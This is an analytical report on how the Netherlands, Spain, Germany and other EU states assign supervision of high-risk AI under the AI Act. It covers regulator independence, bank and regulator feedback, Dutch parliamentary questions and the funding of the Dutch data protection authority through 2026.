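The table compares supervision of four high-risk systems. The Dutch column follows the bill and the government's letter of April 2026. The Spanish column follows the draft of March 2025, and only the German column describes law in force.

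| System | Netherlands (proposed) | Spain (2025 draft) | Germany (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool used by a company | AP | AESIA | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Bank's credit scoring | AFM and DNB | Bank of Spain | BaFin |
| AI in a medical device | IGJ | Existing medical device authority | Existing medical device authorities |
| Police face recognition | AP | AEPD | Independent chamber for federal police, Land authorities for Land police |

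The three countries differ most on CV screening, for which the Act sets no default supervisor. A company selling the same tool in all three would deal with a data protection authority in the Netherlands, a specialised AI agency in Spain and a regulator of telecoms and energy networks in Germany. The tool would have to meet the same requirements everywhere, but the supervisors have different experience and little case law to guide them, so they could set different priorities. If the company had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would normally supervise it in all three countries.

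The table's entries for credit scoring and medical devices are almost the same for all three countries because their governments followed the defaults in Article 74. The remaining difference in finance arises because the Netherlands and Spain already divided financial supervision between several bodies, while Germany had BaFin.

The Netherlands and Spain chose their data protection authorities to supervise police face recognition. Germany created the chamber for federal bodies and left the rest to the Länder, so a German police force's supervisor depends on whether the federal government or a Land runs the force. Each Land must still meet the Act's conditions on independence.

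The differences are larger for the courts' own AI. The Dutch bill and the Spanish draft both assign supervision to bodies within the justice system. Germany makes an outside regulator, the chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, responsible for high-risk AI in the federal courts, an approach the Dutch government decided against. The chamber may not interfere in how judges decide cases. Land authorities are responsible for high-risk AI in the Land courts.

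### How many states have designated authorities

Telecoms regulators are a common choice. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026) surveyed 19 European countries in April 2026 and found that nine had given or planned to give these regulators enforcement powers. The Future of Life Institute's overview lists only the communications regulator as a market surveillance authority for Cyprus and Lithuania. The Czech Republic, Portugal and Romania proposed to give theirs the main role. These regulators already have technical staff and experience supervising companies, and choosing them avoids the years it takes to set up a new agency.

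Most countries that had a plan in the Cullen survey divided enforcement among several authorities. Finland has done so by law since 1 January 2026, with its transport and communications agency as contact point. France and Sweden proposed similar systems, and the consumer protection directorate would coordinate the French one. Poland is one of the few countries to follow Spain in creating a new supervisor. The lower house of its parliament voted in June 2026 for a Commission on Development and Safety of AI.

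The number of states counted as finished depends on the measure used. In March 2026 Marcelin found eight contact points on the European Commission's list, including three whose designation was not final. In April the Commission still marked Spain, Luxembourg and Slovenia as not final, and the list had no entry for Denmark or Finland, although both had laws in force. The list is therefore a poor measure of which states have working authorities.

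The Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority as of 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12, including the Netherlands and Spain, had proposed or announced authorities or had designated one of the two. The remaining six, including Austria and Belgium, had designated neither. Germany's law raised the total to at least ten of 27, almost a year after the deadline. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that have not designated a market surveillance authority.

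## How the Dutch and other models have been judged, 2025 to December 2026

The rules for Annex III high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so nobody can yet judge a national model by how well it enforces them. Researchers, regulators, banks and members of parliament have instead judged the models' design, looking mostly at how many authorities a state uses, how independent they are, how they divide the work and who pays for them.

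### A comparison of 14 national plans

Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, compared the plans that were public just before the August 2025 deadline. The study covers how states set up their supervisory systems in more detail than earlier surveys, such as Parisini and Dervishaj's conference paper *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* (2025).

From February to July 2025, Pinto searched official websites, press articles and legal blogs for draft laws and announcements. Pinto found plans for four large states (Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain) and ten smaller ones (Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, Latvia, Lithuania, the Czech Republic, Slovenia, Bulgaria and Cyprus), counted the authorities in each, and noted whether they included the data protection authority and whether the state was creating a new body.

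Most member states' plans concentrated the notifying role, divided market surveillance among several authorities, and relied more on existing institutions than on new ones. Data protection authorities often became market surveillance authorities, though some states left them out. One week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 member states had not submitted an implementing law.

The 2026 Dutch plan matches this pattern for market surveillance, which it gives to ten existing authorities. It differs on the notifying role, which stays with several ministers. The spread of market surveillance across authorities results partly from the defaults in Article 74 of the Act.

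The study is a limited guide to what states finally chose. The German plan was an unofficial draft from before the 2025 federal election, and the Bulgarian one came from a minor party. Pinto relied on machine translation for many documents and left out product authorities unless a national law or draft named them, so the real number of supervisors is higher. The study omits 13 states, including the Netherlands, for lack of public information. The AP and the RDI had published their final advice eight months earlier, but the Dutch government had not yet said whether it would follow the advice.

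Counting authorities also can't show whether they have enough staff or work well together.

### Independence from government

The EDPB's 2024 request that states choose their data protection authorities also counts against the German model, which gives those authorities no market surveillance role at federal level. For policing and migration, Germany relies on an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur to meet this objection, although the chamber's members also run the rest of the regulator and have to keep the two roles apart. The objection is weaker for a company's hiring software, because the state is not the user and the Act sets only its general standard of independence.

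Spain and Italy raise a different concern because their main supervisors are close to the government. The Act permits this for most AI, but a government agency may be reluctant to act against a ministry or another public body. Spain's 2025 draft assigned police, border and court AI to more independent bodies, but AESIA would still have supervised AI in state schools. In Italy, an agency that supervised police AI would need the same freedom from instructions as a data protection authority, a condition that is hard for a government agency to meet.

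The Dutch plan is only partly free of this problem, because the RDI and the transport inspectorate belong to ministries.

The AP has also faced criticism over its independence from the companies it supervises. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that its new chair, Geert Potjewijd, was previously a lawyer at the firm De Brauw and defended TikTok, Uber, Meta and Booking.com in European court cases. Privacy groups such as Bits of Freedom think this history damages the AP's credibility, while others see it as useful expertise. The bill would limit the chair's influence over AI cases, because a different board member would be responsible for them and have to agree to every decision.

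### What the Dutch regulators thought

The AP welcomed the plan of April 2026. Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol* reported that Aleid Wolfsen, then the AP's chair, said the government had adopted the advice of the AP and the RDI almost completely. This is fair for the AP's own fields, apart from the courts, but less so for the RDI, because the government dropped the proposal to let the RDI handle cases that cross product fields. Both regulators had helped to design the plan and would gain new work from it, so their approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

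The financial conduct regulator (AFM) was more critical. In its assessment of 11 June, *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2026), the AFM was positive about much of the bill but objected to how the bill divided powers between it and the central bank (DNB). It thought the division would hinder effective supervision and did not fully fit the "twin peaks" model of Dutch financial supervision, in which the AFM supervises how financial firms treat their customers and DNB supervises whether they are financially sound.

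The AFM wanted both itself and DNB to supervise the bans and the high-risk requirements, each from its own mandate, according to TradeInformer's *AFM says Dutch AI Act implementing bill is workable*. A faulty credit-scoring model, for example, can treat applicants unfairly, which concerns the AFM, and lead a bank to misjudge the risk of its loans, which concerns DNB. A single supervisor may miss the fault outside its mandate, but if both supervise the model, they need to agree on who asks the bank for what.

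The AFM also said that effective supervision would depend on data-sharing arrangements and enough capacity, according to Drimble's *Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening uitvoerbaar, maar aanpassingen nodig voor effectief toezicht* (2026).

### What the banks wanted

The Dutch banking association (NVB) liked the plan's main idea. Its *Consultatiereactie* of 28 May 2026 calls the basic structure clear and recognisable and says that sector regulators know the context in which banks use AI. Most of the response is about unclear boundaries.

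The government has left the division of responsibility between the AFM and DNB to a later ministerial regulation. Until that exists, a bank may not know which of the two is responsible in a particular case. The NVB also could not tell whether the AFM would supervise the transparency duties for everything a financial firm does or only for its financial services. A chatbot that answers questions from a bank's job applicants would fall under the AFM only on the first reading.

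The NVB also wanted the AFM and DNB, rather than the AP, to supervise the software banks use to hire and manage staff. It cited Article 74(6), which names financial supervisors for AI used by financial institutions. That article gives the banks little support, because by default it covers only AI directly connected with financial services. Germany applies the same limit. The better argument is the practical one that the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III are the same in every field and a bank could explain its methods to one set of supervisors.

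The banks' association, the NVB, was also concerned about the AP's several roles, saying it was not always clear which one the AP would be acting in. The AP would coordinate AI supervision, but it could also approach a bank as privacy regulator and, as a fundamental rights authority, ask the AFM or DNB for information about the bank. The bill separates the AP's AI staff from its data protection staff, but that alone does not make clear to a bank which rules apply to a request.

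Sharing information between regulators carries a risk, because banks use AI to detect money laundering and terrorist financing, and criminals who learned how these systems work could adapt to avoid detection. The NVB therefore asked for strict confidentiality. That would need to be compatible with the AFM's wish for good data sharing, for example through rules on which details a supervisor may pass on.

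Developers of general-purpose models can follow an EU code of practice to meet their own duties. The NVB also did not know how far a bank that turns such a model into a high-risk system could rely on the developer's compliance with the code when a national authority examined the bank's system. The AI omnibus leaves the system under national supervision when the bank and the developer are unrelated companies, but it does not settle how far the bank can rely on the developer's compliance.

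Banks pay for the AFM and DNB through levies, so the NVB asked whether the benefits of supervision by sector regulators would outweigh higher costs.

### Parliament's questions

Five parties in the lower house sent the government written questions about the April letter, and the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken collected them. The Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat had already addressed some of these points in the letter or the bill. The table lists the main questions alongside what the letter and the bill provide.

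| Question | Party | Position in the April letter and bill |
|---|---|---|
| Why spread supervision over ten authorities? | VVD | Organisations keep the regulators they know |
| How will the authorities interpret the Act in the same way? | D66, VVD, CDA, JA21 | The AP and the RDI coordinate, and all authorities agree on a protocol |
| Who leads when powers overlap? | JA21 | No rule |
| How will people know which authority to approach? | CDA | The RDI is the single point of contact |
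| What can authorities do before the law takes effect? | JA21 | They can use only their powers under other laws |
| When will the funding be clear? | D66, PRO, CDA | No date |
| Could the Commission start infringement proceedings? | VVD | Not discussed |
| How does the plan compare with other states' choices? | D66 | Not discussed |

The VVD argued that the letter described the choice to spread supervision without justifying it. That is a fair criticism of the letter, but much of the spread follows from the Act. Seven of the ten authorities are product inspectorates or financial supervisors, which the Act makes the default in their fields. The government could have departed from those defaults if it had grounds to, but it wrote in the letter that it saw none. It did concentrate supervision in the fields without a default, giving most of them to the AP. Only the two judicial officers are on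 the list purely because the government chose them. Replacing them with the AP, as the regulators had advised, would have left eight authorities.

JA21's question about overlap is harder to answer from the documents. The party asked which regulator would ultimately take the lead when, for example, one AI application affects privacy, working conditions and healthcare, and what instruments the AP and the RDI would have to enforce coordination. Under the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, neither the AP nor the RDI can overrule another authority. The protocol could name a lead authority for each type of case, but the bill provides no way to settle a disagreement between two authorities about what the protocol means.

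To make coordination more concrete, D66 asked whether the AP and the RDI could draw up joint enforcement frameworks, guidance on interpretation or a shared supervision agenda. Published guidance would help companies even if it didn't bind the other authorities, because an inspectorate that departed from it would probably have to explain why.

The number of Dutch authorities is not unusual, since Ireland designated 15. D66 was also concerned about companies that work in several countries, and a Dutch protocol cannot help with differences between states. Dealing with those differences is partly the job of the AI Board, which advises the Commission and consists mainly of one representative from each member state. The board has a permanent group in which market surveillance and notifying authorities cooperate. The NVB had also complained that cooperation with European supervisors, such as the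 AI Office and the European Central Bank, received too little attention in the Dutch proposal.

Several parties doubted that the authorities would have enough expertise. JA21 pointed out that AI specialists are scarce, which is a problem for ten authorities recruiting at the same time. Under the Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can support national authorities on request, which Pinto says gives all member states equal access to expertise. But the panel also supports the AI Office, and it cannot replace inspectors who do the daily work.

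PRO also criticised the EU, asking whether the Commission's supervision of the largest models would be vulnerable to lobbying and political pressure, given that AI rules had come up in negotiations with the United States. The Dutch government cannot solve this through its own bill, because the Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising these models.

The VVD wanted more room for experiments. It asked why the government planned only one regulatory sandbox, how a single sandbox could serve companies working on land, at sea, in the air and online, and whether the whole country could become a sandbox. Extending the sandbox to the whole country would achieve little under the government's plan, because the sandbox offers advice and cannot suspend rules.

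### Who pays

In their final advice of November 2024, *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland*, the AP and the RDI wrote that regulators could take on new tasks only with enough money and capacity. They explicitly included sector regulators that would help with supervision without becoming market surveillance authorities.

In its letter of April 2026, the government said the new tasks might require extra money or a change of priorities within existing budgets, and that the proposed authorities were working out the costs. PRO thought it unrealistic to assume that the Act would not raise costs considerably, and warned that without enough money the AP would have to choose between its tasks. D66 asked the government to agree that existing supervision must not suffer.

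In September 2026 the national budget gave the AP €56.8 million for 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026. The cut was €3.8 million smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but larger cuts are due from 2028 and would reduce the budget to €49.4 million by 2030. The AP says it needs €100 million. According to Monterie, it already struggles to handle privacy complaints on time. Sandra Molenaar, director of the consumer organisation Consumentenbond, called the cuts incomprehensible and said the rise of AI required a stronger regulator.

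These figures cover all of the AP's work, so they do not show how much it can spend on AI. The government could still add money for the AI Act when it decides how to fund the bill. Otherwise, the AP would have to pay for its new task from a shrinking budget. The bill ranks AI supervision equally with data protection, so the AP could not simply give AI lower priority.

Members of parliament discussed the issue in the economic affairs budget debate on 17 November 2026. In the motion *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig*, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) and their colleague Zwinkels note that Article 70(3) requires member states to give their supervisors sufficient resources, and that the government has not yet reserved money from 2028 onwards for supervising the Act and monitoring the impact of AI on fundamental rights. They ask the government to find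 out what supervision requires and to inform parliament before the 2027 spring budget memorandum.

The request is modest, since it asks for an inventory, not a particular sum. It largely asks for work that the government said in April the authorities were already doing. Three members still thought the request necessary seven months later, which suggests that parliament had not received a usable estimate.

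### The bill and the powers available until it passes

The Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering had planned to take a revised version of the bill to the cabinet around the summer of 2026, but the government can submit it to parliament only once all the necessary funding is in place. If no money is reserved from 2028, as stated in the motion, the funding was still incomplete in mid-November.

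If the government waits for the spring budget memorandum to find the money, parliament will receive the bill in the spring of 2027 at the earliest. Both houses would then have only a few months to pass it before the high-risk rules for Annex III start on 2 December 2027. An earlier funding decision would make this easier, but the authorities also need time to recruit staff and agree on their protocol.

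A company whose chatbot fails to tell people they are talking to AI is breaking the Act, but no Dutch authority can fine it under the Act until the law takes effect. Other laws cover part of the gap. The AP and the consumer authority can use their existing powers, and the RDI can act on algorithms that affect the stability and security of telecoms networks.

PRO asked who could intervene when technology companies scrape images of faces, and gave Meta as an example. The Act bans such scraping only when it is untargeted and done to create or expand face recognition databases, which is narrower than what the party described. Images of identifiable people are also personal data, so data protection law can apply whether or not a company builds such a database. The missing Dutch law therefore matters less here than for manipulative AI that uses no personal data.

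The authorities can also give advice before they have powers to enforce the Act. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the AP told certain organisations to start preparing for the test they must carry out from December 2027 before using high-risk AI systems. Such guidance can help organisations that want to comply, but it puts little pressure on those that do not.

PRO also asked when the government would evaluate the new system and how it would collect reports of problems. Germany's law already sets dates for its evaluations, which should provide some of the first official evidence of how a national model works in practice.
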